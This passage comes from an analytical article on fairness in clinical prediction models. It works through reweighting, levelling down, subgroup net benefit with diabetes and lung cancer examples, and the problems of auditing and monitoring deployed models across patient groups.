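The last method came closest to equality, but Sogancioglu and colleagues rejected it because it significantly reduced the F1 score. They preferred reweighting, which gives more influence to under-represented combinations such as women with a violent incident. For depression, no method significantly improved the clinicians' first-choice metric, although some improved others. A developer who reported only those others could have claimed success without significantly improving the metric the clinicians cared about most.

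Reweighting narrowed the gaps here without measurably lowering the F1 score, so the poor record of penalties does not extend to every fairness method. However, the ratios do not show how the gaps narrowed. The false-positive ratio would rise if the model wrongly flagged either fewer men or more women. The clinicians would not accept missing more violent men to improve a fairness metric, because men's aggression is typically more physical. They were somewhat more tolerant of missed cases among women. They would need the error rates for each sex to know whether the reweighted model met their wishes.

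### Levelling down and minimum standards

Levelling down means reaching equality by making results worse for the better-served group. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, argue that strict equality tends to have this effect in practice. Levelling down is tempting because it is easier to make a model worse than to improve it for an underserved group, which may require new data or a new test.

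Suppose groups A and B each have 100 cases of a disease, and the three models below produce the same number of false alarms.

| | Cases found in A | Cases found in B | Gap | Cases missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85 | 70 | 15 | 45 |
| Levelled-down model | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Model with better data on both groups | 88 | 78 | 10 | 34 |

Equal opportunity favours the second model, which misses 15 more cases in group A and finds no additional cases in group B. Under a minimum standard of 75% in every group, the first two models would fail and the third would pass. The main attraction of such a standard is that a developer can meet it only by improving results for the group that falls short. Matos and colleagues note that some researchers recommend a minimum standard instead of parity, although the question remains debated. The clinicians in the Dutch study similarly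 asked developers to improve outcomes for the disadvantaged group instead of reducing accuracy for the other.

A good argument for parity is that a minimum standard offers no protection when it is measured against faulty labels. In the earlier example, the model that copied diagnoses detected 100% of recorded cases in both groups, so it would have met any minimum, but it missed 40% of the ill patients in group B. The gap in selection rates at least gave the auditor a reason to investigate.

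Parity also makes more sense when care is scarce. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, argue that fairness concerns apply specifically to "polar" decisions, in which people generally prefer one result to the other, such as the allocation of a scarce treatment that would help every candidate. If a programme has 100 places, moving ten from group A to group B takes care away from ten people but gives it to ten others. With levelling down in the table above, nobody receives what group A loses.

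When all groups meet a minimum detection rate, whether a remaining gap between them matters depends partly on how much harm it does, which detection rates alone cannot show.

### Deriving net benefit

Net benefit brings the harm of wrong decisions into the comparison. To derive it, let a be the value of a true positive, b of a false positive, c of a false negative and d of a true negative. In a group of N patients, the average value of using the model is

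U = (a × TP + b × FP + c × FN + d × TN) / N

The threshold t is the risk at which treating a patient is exactly as good as not treating them:

a × t + b × (1 − t) = c × t + d × (1 − t)

Rearranging gives

(d − b) / (a − c) = t / (1 − t)

The left-hand side is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the benefit of treating an ill one. The weight of one ninth for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, came from this ratio.

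Now write π for prevalence. The group has π × N patients with the outcome, so FN = π × N − TP, and similarly TN = (1 − π) × N − FP. Substituting these into the first equation gives

U = d − (d − c) × π + (a − c) × [TP − t/(1 − t) × FP] / N

Only the part in square brackets depends on the model. Anyone comparing two models in the same group can ignore the first two terms and use the benefit of one true positive as the unit, so that a − c = 1. What remains is

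net benefit = [TP − t/(1 − t) × FP] / N

At a 10% threshold, ADNEX had 414 true positives and 164 false positives among 894 women, so its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894 = 0.443. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have produced 434 true positives and 460 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.428. Compared with that, using the model was equivalent to finding about 14 more true positives per 1,000 women with no extra false positives.

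### Why subgroup net benefit puts prevalence back

This derivation drops terms that are the same for every model within a group but differ between groups when prevalence differs. When nobody receives treatment, net benefit is zero in every group, although the group with more disease is worse off. Comparing net benefit directly can make the sicker group look better off, because a perfect model's net benefit equals the group's prevalence.

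Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore restore the prevalence term. They also change the unit to d − c, the difference between being healthy and being ill without treatment. Setting d = 1 and c = 0 gives

subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × [TP − t/(1 − t) × FP] / N

The preprint applies this formula to a diabetes model and a lung cancer screening model.

| Term | Meaning | Diabetes | Lung cancer |
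|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − π | Share of the group without the outcome, which is its score if nobody receives treatment | 0.938 (Asian) to 0.980 (White) | 0.993 (most deprived fifth) to 0.998 (least deprived) |
| t | Decision threshold | 15% | 1.5% |
| t/(1 − t) | Harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive | 0.176 | 0.015 |
| λ | Treatment weight, (a − c) / (d − c): how far treatment makes up for having the outcome | 0.58 | 0.20 |

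A score of 1 means that the outcome places no burden on the group, and a score of 0 means that everyone has the outcome and nobody receives treatment. A treatment weight of 1 would describe a complete cure, and a weight of 0 a treatment with no effect. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues set the weight equal to a treatment's relative risk reduction. The weight for a diabetes prevention programme is 0.58 because the programme reduced the risk of diabetes by 58%. The weight for lung cancer screening is 0.20, the estimated reduction in deaths from lung cancer.

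Suppose 600 of 10,000 people will develop diabetes. A model correctly refers 200 of the 600 to the prevention programme and refers another 500 people unnecessarily. The score without a model is 1 − 0.06 = 0.94. The model adds 0.58 × (200 − 0.176 × 500) / 10,000, or about 0.0065, for a score of 0.9465.

It follows from the formula that the score for a whole population is the average of the groups' scores, weighted by group size. So if there is enough treatment for everyone, a developer can maximise the overall benefit by choosing the best model for each group, with no need to reduce one group's benefit to match another's.

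Even a perfect model, with TP = π × N and FP = 0, has a score of 1 − (1 − λ) × π, so groups with different prevalence will have different scores unless the treatment is a complete cure. Equal subgroup net benefit is therefore a poor target for a prediction model. It is more informative to compare each group's score before and after the model comes into use and check whether the lowest score rises.

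### Diabetes: a benefit that reduces inequality

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues published their paper in *Epidemiology* on 31 December 2025. The 2024 preprint describes a model that estimates the risk of type 2 diabetes within five years, developed on 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a research database. Doctors would refer people with a risk above 15% to a diet and exercise programme. That threshold implies that between five and six unnecessary referrals do as much harm as one useful referral does good.

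The scores below are per 10,000 people. The model in the table uses ethnicity as a predictor.

| | Asian | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,303 | 7,476 | 8,363 | 450,214 |
| Developed diabetes within five years | 6.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| **Score if nobody is referred** | 9,380 | 9,572 | 9,679 | 9,801 |
| **Score with the model** | 9,435 | 9,597 | 9,690 | 9,808 |
| **Gain** | 55 | 25 | 11 | 7 |

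Every group gains, and the Asian group, which starts with the lowest score, gains the most. Its gain is equivalent to preventing 55 cases of diabetes per 10,000 people, after subtracting the harm of unnecessary referrals. The gap between the White and Asian groups falls from 421 to 373, a reduction of 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66).

According to the formula, a perfect model would reduce the gap by 58%, from 421 to 177, so this model achieved about a fifth of the possible reduction. Achieving the rest would require better prediction, and closing the remaining gap of 177 would require a more effective programme or action on the causes of diabetes. Asian participants gained the most per person, but White participants received more of the total benefit because UK Biobank is overwhelmingly White. The model's benefit is equivalent to roughly 300 prevented cases among White participants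 and fewer than 60 among Asian participants.

A smaller gap is not enough to justify a policy. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tried referring a random 5% of people, which narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants by 25, but only because it harmed the White group more than the Asian group. (The formula implies a narrowing of about 14 on average.) This is levelling down, and subgroup net benefit reveals it because both groups' scores fall. The policy would satisfy statistical parity, since random referral selects the same proportion of every group.

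These results assume that the programme works equally well for everyone and that people referred to it attend. If referral worked only half as well for Asian participants, perhaps because fewer attended, their gain would fall from 55 to about 28, and the gap would narrow by about 20 instead of 48. The formula allows a different treatment weight for each group, but choosing the weights requires evidence. UK Biobank contained only 640 Asian and 320 Black participants who developed diabetes, so the estimates for these groups are less precise than the one for White participants.

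### Lung cancer: sharing a limited number of scans

The conflict between total benefit and equality arises again when there is not enough treatment for everyone above the threshold. The preprint's second model estimates the six-year risk of lung cancer for 480,488 people, divided into fifths by how deprived their area is. Everyone with a risk of at least 1.5% would receive a CT scan.

Without a limit on scans, the model selects 4.8% of the population, and every deprivation fifth gains. The most deprived fifth gains the most, at 5.0 per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 5.8), and the gap between the most and least deprived fifths narrows from 42 to 38. The gains are small because lung cancer is rare and screening prevents only some deaths.

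Suppose now that the health service can scan only 3% of the population. Scanning the people with the highest risk, wherever they live, produces the greatest total benefit. Reserving more scans for the most deprived fifth requires a lower risk threshold there and a higher one elsewhere. Moving 100 scans from people with a 3% risk to people with a 2% risk would reach one fewer person with lung cancer on average.

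Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept those for which no other pair was better both for the whole population and for the most deprived fifth. A health service can choose a policy from this set, called a Pareto front, according to how much weight it gives to each group.

| Limit on scans | Difference in overall score across the front | Difference in the most deprived fifth's score |
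|---|---|---|
| 3% of the population | 0.8 per 10,000 | 4.2 per 10,000 |
| 1% of the population | 0.7 per 10,000 | 2.8 per 10,000 |

The preprint describes the overall differences as very small and the differences for the most deprived as relatively large. This comparison makes the trade-off look better than it is, because the columns have different denominators. A gain of 4.2 per 10,000 in one fifth of the population adds only 0.84 to the overall score. For the overall score to fall by 0.8, the other four-fifths would have to lose about 2 on average, which is more than the roughly 1.3 they gained from screening without a limit. The figures are therefore hard to reconcile, and the true size of the trade-off is uncertain.

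A formula can show how many early diagnoses one group would lose to benefit another group, but somebody has to decide whether that is fair. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that a health service can also avoid this trade-off by paying for more scans.

### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

Developers also try to make models fairer by changing which patient attributes the models use. *The impact of race, ethnicity, and sex on fairness* (2025) used data on 39,090 patients to examine the role of these attributes in models that predict which patients with glaucoma will need incisional surgery. A change in selection rates after a developer adds or removes an attribute is hard to interpret because it can come from better estimates or from new errors. Measures of benefit can help distinguish the two.

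In the diabetes example, removing ethnicity for the sake of fairness would have made the model less useful to Asian participants, the group at highest risk. Without ethnicity, the model underestimated their risk, and their gain fell by more than half, from 55 to about 23 per 10,000 (difference 32, 95% confidence interval 16 to 49). Training a separate model for each ethnic group did no better than using ethnicity as an ordinary predictor.

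The benefit is not always this large. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* describes a study by Coots and colleagues of risk predictions for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Predictions made without race were substantially miscalibrated across racial and ethnic groups, yet including race brought only a small clinical benefit. This can happen because a more accurate estimate helps a patient only if it changes a decision. A small correction changes decisions only for patients close to the decision threshold, for whom the benefits and harms of treatment are nearly equal.

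*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. If the risk is at least 2%, the calculator recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. The first version used race as a predictor, but in 2022 the developers replaced race with the duration of the fever and any previous infection.

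The revision made true-positive rates significantly more equal between Black children and other children. It also changed who would get a catheter.

| Recommendation after removing race | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter newly recommended | 27 | 8 |
| Catheter no longer recommended | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

Anderson and colleagues then used a decision tree to follow each child from the catheter decision to antibiotics, possible antibiotic resistance and the eventual result. They gave each result a value, called its utility, and averaged these values, weighted by probability. The average was almost identical for the two versions, at 0.950. The gap between Black children and other children fell from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant (P = 0.44). They conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes.

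That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The gap in outcomes more than halved, and a non-significant result in fewer than 300 children does not show that nothing changed. The statistics also seem inconsistent, since the reported change of 0.0083 is about three times its standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally be significant. More importantly, the utilities come from the amounts an insurer or patient might pay for each sequence of events, so the fairness metric has the same weakness that made cost a poor label for health need.

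Anderson and colleagues nevertheless reasonably criticize net benefit for adding up gains and losses in proportion. This means net benefit cannot represent the preferences of a parent who would accept many unnecessary tests to avoid a small chance of a catastrophe. A decision tree can represent such preferences and can include several decisions in a row. But it requires many more assumptions, so an auditor will find it harder to check them all.

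### What subgroup net benefit inherits from faulty labels

Subgroup net benefit is a performance-dependent metric because its true positives, false positives and prevalence all come from the label. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not account for measurement errors that differ between groups. Adding prevalence back makes the metric more sensitive to these errors, because an undiagnosed patient then counts as healthy in the group's starting score.

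In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 patients, 200 people in each group are ill. Doctors have diagnosed all 200 in group A but only 120 in group B, and a model copies the diagnoses perfectly. The table gives scores per 1,000 patients, using the threshold and treatment weight from the diabetes example. Its last row describes a better model that also finds 40 of the 80 undiagnosed patients in group B.

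| | Group A | Group B, according to the record | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 800 | 880 | 800 |
| Model that copies diagnoses | 916 | 950 | 870 |
| Model that also finds 40 undiagnosed patients | 916 | 946 | 893 |

According to the record, group B is better off than group A before and after the model is introduced. In reality, the groups start out equal, and the model leaves group B 46 points behind group A. An auditor who wanted to help the group with the lowest recorded score would direct resources to group A.

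Comparing gains instead of scores removes part of the error. The model that copies diagnoses adds 70 points to group B's score whether the auditor uses recorded diagnoses or true disease status, because it flags none of the undiagnosed patients. The error remains for the better model, which finds 40 of those patients. Finding them raises group B's score by 23 points, but appears to lower it by 4 because they count as false positives against the recorded diagnoses. A developer who chose between the two models by subgroup net benefit, calculated from recorded diagnoses, would reject the one that finds more of the ill patients.

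The same difficulty affects the 2022 statin study. Pfohl and colleagues recommend finding out how the label is inaccurate, then repeating the assessment with an outcome whose errors are unlikely to differ between groups. The blood test of a random sample described earlier could supply such an outcome. If it showed that prevalence in group B was 20% rather than 12%, the auditor could correct the starting score and, if the sample included enough flagged patients, the counts of true and false positives.

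## Audits and monitoring of models in use

Developers evaluate a model on past patients, whose outcomes are already on record. Once a hospital starts using the model, it can count the flagged patients in each group from the first day, but outcome labels become harder to obtain and less reliable. Some are recorded months later, and others are never recorded because nobody tests the patient. Labels are also less reliable because successful treatment prompted by an alert can prevent the outcome the model predicted.

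According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), impossibility theorems limit what an auditor can learn about performance and fairness without labels. Selection rates illustrate the difficulty. In the first worked example, the model flagged 17% of group B, where 10% of patients had the outcome. If prevalence in that group rose to 15%, the selection rate would rise to 20.5%, even with the same model and error rates. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves more generally that when only prevalence changes within the groups, some fairness criteria stay fixed, but a model that satisfied statistical parity during development can violate it in use.

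### Late, missing and altered labels

When a model predicts death within a year, some outcomes are not known until a year after the prediction, and an audit that uses only the outcomes known so far can misstate the model's performance. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die within the year, 50 of them in the first six months. The model flagged 45 of the 50 who died early, 25 of the 50 who died later and 90 of the survivors. After a year, its true-positive rate is 70% and its positive predictive value is 44%. At six months, it seems to have a true-positive rate of 90%, because only the early deaths count, and a positive predictive value of 28%, because flagged patients who will die later count as false positives. If deaths come earlier in one group than in another, the measured gap between the groups will be wrong too. The auditor can include only patients with a full year of follow-up, but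 the result then describes how the model performed a year ago.

Missing labels can make a model look best in the group with the least access to testing. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 ill patients, and the model flags 60 of them in each group. Doctors test every flagged patient. They also test some unflagged patients for other reasons, more often in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
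| Ill patients flagged and tested | 60 | 60 |
| Ill patients not flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Unflagged ill patients whom doctors test anyway | 20 | 4 |
| **True-positive rate according to the record** | 75% | 94% |
| **Actual true-positive rate** | 60% | 60% |

Doctors have found fewer of the cases that the model missed in group B than in group A. As a result, the model appears to miss far fewer cases in group B, where the record contains 64 cases, compared with 80 in group A.

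A hospital can also miss outcomes that occur elsewhere. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and note that they may have undercounted readmissions because some patients may have gone to other hospitals. A correctly flagged patient who is readmitted elsewhere counts as a false alarm. If patients in one group use other hospitals more often, the model's positive predictive value will look lower for that group.

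Treatment can distort the fairness metrics of a model in use. Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, and that 100 in each would have the outcome without treatment. In each group, the model flags 80 of those 100 patients and 90 of the other 900. Staff then treat the flagged patients, which prevents half of the outcomes among them in group A but only a quarter in group B, perhaps because staff respond more slowly there.

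| | Either group, without treatment | Group A, after treatment | Group B, after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with the outcome | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Unflagged patients with the outcome | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Selection rate** | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| **True-positive rate** | 80% | 67% | 75% |
| **False-positive rate** | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 47% | 24% | 35% |

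The model is equally accurate in both groups, but every label-based measure in the table is better for group B, even though that group benefits less from the alerts. If treatment prevented every outcome among flagged patients, the recorded true-positive rate would be zero. The selection rates are correct and equal, but they do not show that staff serve group B less well.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) makes the same point about readmission models, which prompt hospitals to follow up high-risk patients after discharge. Estimates of AUROC and accuracy will be biased unless the auditor adjusts for each patient's chance of receiving follow-up. A hospital could instead withhold the intervention from some patients and observe their outcomes, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory,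 clinical or operational considerations can restrict such untreated comparison groups.

### Monitoring only the untreated patients

Even without a planned comparison group, some patients receive only ordinary care, so further treatment has not altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a hospital can monitor a model on these patients alone. Its motivating example is TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics more often and sooner.

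The result of an audit depends on the metric. Suppose a model correctly estimates a 10% risk for 1,000 patients and a 50% risk for 200 patients, and flags everyone above 30%. Doctors treat 180 of the 200 flagged patients.

| | All patients, without treatment | Untreated patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes among patients with a 10% risk | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Outcomes among patients with a 50% risk | 100 of 200 | 10 of 20 |
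| **True-positive rate** | 50% | 9% |
| **False-positive rate** | 10% | 1% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 50% | 50% |

The error rates are badly distorted and AUROC is biased because most high-risk patients have left the sample. Predictive values and calibration remain valid because they describe patients with a given risk estimate, however many remain.

This works if doctors decide whom to treat using only the model's estimate or other recorded factors that the auditor also takes into account. But doctors often notice something that the record omits, such as how ill a patient looks. The untreated patients are then healthier than treated patients with the same estimate, and the model seems to overestimate risk. Feng and colleagues show that an auditor can still detect a change in calibration if this selection stays the same over time, because the bias cancels when the auditor compares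 later patients with earlier ones.

Stable selection of patients for treatment would let the auditor track changes in each group, but not measure the gap between groups at any one time. If doctors recognise and treat the sickest patients in group A but overlook similar patients in group B, the model will seem to overestimate risk in group A relative to group B even when its estimates are equally good for both.

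Selection may not be stable either. Clinicians' use of TREWS depended on their previous experience with its alerts, and its researchers expected trust to keep changing. Too much trust also makes monitoring harder, because if clinicians treat nearly every flagged patient, few remain untreated and a fault in the high risk estimates takes longer to detect.

Feng and colleagues applied their method to a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method keeps a cumulative sum (CUSUM) of departures from expected performance as patients arrive and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, it raised an alarm for a fixed version of the calculator, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. The researchers used the hospital data to test for a decline in overall calibration, not for differences between groups.

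### Running a model silently

A hospital can run a model for a time without showing anyone its predictions, so that they don't change treatment and thereby alter the outcome labels. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) used data from such a silent run of Epic's deterioration index, which scores hospital patients every 15 minutes. The data covered 13,737 patients at eight hospitals in the American Midwest between January and May 2021. Doctors and nurses still treated patients who were visibly getting worse, so the outcomes reflect ordinary care but not the effects of the index's alerts.

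The AUROC was 0.76 when each score was counted separately and 0.69 when only the highest score from each hospital stay was counted. Byrd and colleagues then divided each group's results by those of a reference group, so a ratio of 1 means parity. Patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity were the only group with an AUROC ratio below 1, at 0.93, and their true-positive ratio was 0.76. Relative to White patients, the true-positive ratio was 0.64 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 1.21 for Black patients.

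The low AUROC ratio for patients of unknown ethnicity matters because audits often drop people with missing group data. Patients of unknown ethnicity accounted for 1,271 of the 13,918 hospital stays in the analysis, five times as many as Hispanic patients. Byrd and colleagues suggest further research on whether patients who do not disclose their ethnicity have a distinct clinical risk profile.

They also combined the AUROC, true-positive and predictive-value ratios into one score for each group. Patients under 60 had a true-positive ratio of 0.56 and a predictive-value ratio of 1.56 compared with older patients. These two ratios average 1.06, so the combined score makes the index look slightly better for younger patients, even though the index detects a much smaller share of their deteriorations.

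The label also depends on hospitals' decisions, because it includes transfer to intensive care. Byrd and colleagues suggest that their hospitals might transfer White patients sooner than equally ill American Indian patients, and that this could explain the apparent disparity. An accurate model should then seem to underestimate White patients' risk, because they would have more transfers than it predicted, but Byrd and colleagues say it would seem to overestimate their risk. Unequal transfers would also tend to leave only the sickest American Indian patients among the recorded cases. Those patients should be easier for the index to detect, so unequal transfers do not fit the low true-positive ratio well.

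Chance may also explain the result for American Indian patients, since only 33 of their hospital stays involved deterioration. Byrd and colleagues call their subgroup comparisons exploratory. They also tried to compare intersecting groups, such as young Black women, but many of these groups had few or no observations.

Results from one hospital system may not apply to another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled validations of the index covering 542,983 hospital stays and found an average AUROC of 0.79. But it attributes 97% of the variation between the results to real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how the index will perform at any particular hospital.

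### The Stanford audit of two mortality models

When the outcome is death within a year, even a silent run takes a long time to produce labels. In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) avoided the wait by asking doctors what they expected to happen. They audited two models at Stanford that help staff choose patients for advance care planning, a conversation about what care a seriously ill person would want. Epic's End-of-Life Index uses 46 inputs and covers all adult patients in the health system. Stanford's own model uses 13,189 inputs and covers only patients in hospital.

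The audit had six steps:

1. Calculate how many labels are necessary to estimate overall calibration with reasonable precision. The answer was 176 in primary care, 66 in general hospital medicine and 19 in inpatient oncology.
2. Retrieve the models' predictions.
3. Ask clinicians the "surprise question" about their own patients: would you be surprised if this patient died within a year? In primary care, the period was two years. "No" counts as a positive label.
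4. Link the answers to the predictions and to each patient's sex, age, race and ethnicity.
5. Compare prevalence, error rates, predictive values and calibration across groups, including combinations of sex with race and ethnicity.
6. Present the results to the people who would decide whether to use the models, and survey them.

Clinicians supplied 344 of the 386 labels requested in primary care and 413 of the 545 requested in hospital medicine. In oncology, two doctors labelled all their own patients. The team then dropped many labels that it could not match to a prediction. In the two hospital settings, it lost about a quarter of the labels for the Epic index and nearly half for the Stanford model.

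| Setting and model | Patients | Positive labels | Selection rate | True-positive rate | Positive predictive value | Observed ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 338 | 20% | 9% | 37% | 83% | 4.1 |
| Oncology, Epic | 150 | 70% | 21% | 27% | 88% | 3.0 |
| Oncology, Stanford | 114 | 69% | 75% | 89% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Hospital medicine, Epic | 305 | 44% | 11% | 20% | 76% | 2.5 |
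| Hospital medicine, Stanford | 225 | 44% | 38% | 69% | 80% | 1.5 |

Both models appear to underestimate risk badly in the last column, at least partly because the label is a doctor's answer to the surprise question. A doctor may say that a patient's death would not be surprising, and the patient may then live for years, so positive answers should outnumber deaths. In primary care, the audit also compared a one-year prediction with a two-year question. In earlier studies, the surprise question detected between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die.

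The comparison between the two models is also biased in the Stanford model's favour, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Clinicians could not see the Epic index, but the Stanford model's flag was already in use and visible to them. One of the two oncologists reported occasionally consulting it when labelling patients with rarer cancers.

The audit found no differences in performance or calibration by sex. The main disparity, which an audit by sex alone would not have found, concerned Hispanic or Latino oncology patients whose recorded race was "Other". The Epic index flagged two of the 22 such patients with a positive label, a true-positive rate of 9% compared with 27% overall. It flagged none of the 13 men among the 22.

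Lu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of the result for the men by repeatedly resampling the patients. This gave an interval from 0% to 0%, because any sample drawn from 13 misses contains only misses. They say they would use an exact method in future, which here gives an interval from 0% to about 25%. If the index really detected 27% of cases among these men, it would miss all 13 about 2% of the time, which is not remarkable in an audit that checks dozens of groups. The calibration results are stronger evidence because they use every patient's estimate. For all the Hispanic patients in this category, positive labels outnumbered predicted deaths by 6.9 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 overall.

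The audit can't show whether the index underestimated these patients' risk or the doctors overestimated it. Lu and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because doctors gave positive labels to similar shares of Hispanic and other patients in oncology. In hospital medicine, however, doctors gave positive labels to only 18% of the Hispanic patients in this category, compared with 44% of all patients, and the audit doesn't establish why.

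Stanford could have identified the same concern with a performance-independent metric, which requires no labels. The published counts imply that the Epic index flagged two of the 30 Hispanic patients in this category (7%) and 30 of the other 120 oncology patients (25%). Because the index scores every adult patient in the health system, Stanford could have compared selection rates for far more people. It would still have needed to check whether differences in age or illness explained the gap.

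The audits took an average of 115 staff hours per setting, spread over eight to ten months. Data processing and analysis took 48 hours. The team spent 24 hours requesting labels and another 24 organising the chocolates offered as an incentive. The clinicians needed about seven hours to answer. Lu and colleagues estimate that a repeat would take 75 hours. All ten decision-makers who answered the survey said that performance by subgroup would affect whether they used a model, and eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits.

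### Sample size and intersecting groups

The 19 labels that Stanford needed in oncology were enough only to roughly estimate calibration across all patients. Comparing groups requires many more labels, and the number depends on the metric.

For a proportion p measured in n patients, the 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a selection rate, n is the number of patients in the group, while for a true-positive rate it is only the number with the outcome. The table below assumes a prevalence of 5% and uses an exact method for true-positive rates based on ten or fewer cases, where the formula is unreliable.

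| Patients in the group | Patients with the outcome | Interval for a selection rate of 17% | Interval for a true-positive rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 15% to 19% | 69% to 91% |
| 200 | 10 | 12% to 22% | 44% to 97% |
| 100 | 5 | 10% to 24% | 28% to 99% |

With 1,000 patients, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points for the selection rate and 11 for the true-positive rate. For the gap between two groups of that size, it is about 3 points for selection rates and 16 for true-positive rates. An auditor would need about 290 cases in each group, or 5,800 patients per group at this prevalence, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true-positive rates of 80% and 70%.

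An audit that reports only statistically significant gaps tends to overlook small groups. *KAISEN* tested this on synthetic data with 15 ways of grouping patients. The size of a gap was only moderately correlated with how often it was significant (rank correlation 0.56), but the correlation rose to 0.78 when each gap was divided by the smallest gap the test could have detected.

Lu and colleagues recommend reporting results for intersecting groups even when the groups are small, as fractions with confidence intervals, so that readers can see that "0%" means none of 13 patients rather than none of 1,300. They also suggest oversampling groups known to be small. Selection rates can also help when groups are small. In the last row of the table, the true-positive rate is nearly useless, but the selection rate of 17% in a group of 100 clearly differs from the 40% in a larger group. An auditor could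 use that difference to decide where to collect labels.

### Fairness drift over ten years

An audit result can also go out of date. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied fairness drift, a change over time in the performance gap between groups. Using records of 1,739,666 operations at US Veterans Affairs hospitals, they trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then evaluated them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also tested versions that were automatically recalibrated whenever overall calibration worsened. This happened twice for the mortality model, four times for the pneumonia model and six times for the readmission model.

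At the start, the readmission model's true-positive rate was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men, and its specificity was 11 points higher. Such differences are expected because women had fewer readmissions and both sexes had the same decision threshold. The gaps later changed in several ways.

| Gap | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission: accuracy for women and men | Widened | Returned to near its original size |
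| Death: accuracy for women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy for women and men | Widened | No clear effect on the trend |
| Pneumonia: accuracy for Black and White patients | Widened | Still widened, although accuracy improved for both |
| Pneumonia: calibration for women and men | Narrowed | Stayed stable, and was wider in later years than without updates |

The last row shows the danger of monitoring only the calibration gap between men and women. Without updates, the gap narrowed because the estimates for men became worse, which is a form of levelling down. Updating improved the estimates for men more than those for women, which restored the gap. An auditor who judged the two versions by parity in calibration would have preferred the version without updates.

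Accuracy was higher for women than for men from the start, by 9 to 13 points, so a widening gap meant that men fell further behind. Updating also reduced the readmission model's true-positive rate across all patients to below its original level, a drop that was not visible from accuracy alone.

Men had ten times as many operations as women, so a procedure that monitors all patients together mostly responds to errors in men. Monitoring women separately would be difficult even in this national dataset, because they had only about 3,700 operations per quarter and fewer than 1% ended in death. That is at most about 37 deaths, and a true-positive rate of 80% based on 37 cases has a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Small numbers also prevented the study from examining racial groups other than Black and White patients. The study used a strict significance level of 0.01 but tested many trends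 without correcting for multiple testing, so single results are less reliable than the overall finding that gaps can move in either direction.

A change in performance may also reflect a change in how a hospital uses the model. Davis and colleagues (2022) describe a suicide risk model at Vanderbilt. At first, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who went on to have suicidal thoughts or attempt suicide. In February 2021 the figure rose to 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader population. Among the kinds of patients it originally scored, the figure was only 22. A hospital that compares groups over time has to check that it is still scoring the same kinds of patients in each group.

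Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests one gap every quarter with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 87%, assuming that the tests are independent. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, says that repeated monitoring must control for this. But a suitable alarm limit is hard to set. *KAISEN* used a CUSUM to monitor the gap in error rates in synthetic data. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated patients were drawn than on the disease, and a limit tuned on one population did not transfer to another.

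Research from 2026 adds little evidence on fairness drift in real patients. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, from August, followed a fixed 2016 model of severe tooth loss through 2024. The model's ability to rank people stayed broadly stable while its calibration changed, so monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the drift. The study left subgroup comparisons to future work. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a review from September, found only one study that reported subgroup performance in the way the review recommends, and none that had set a minimum standard in advance.

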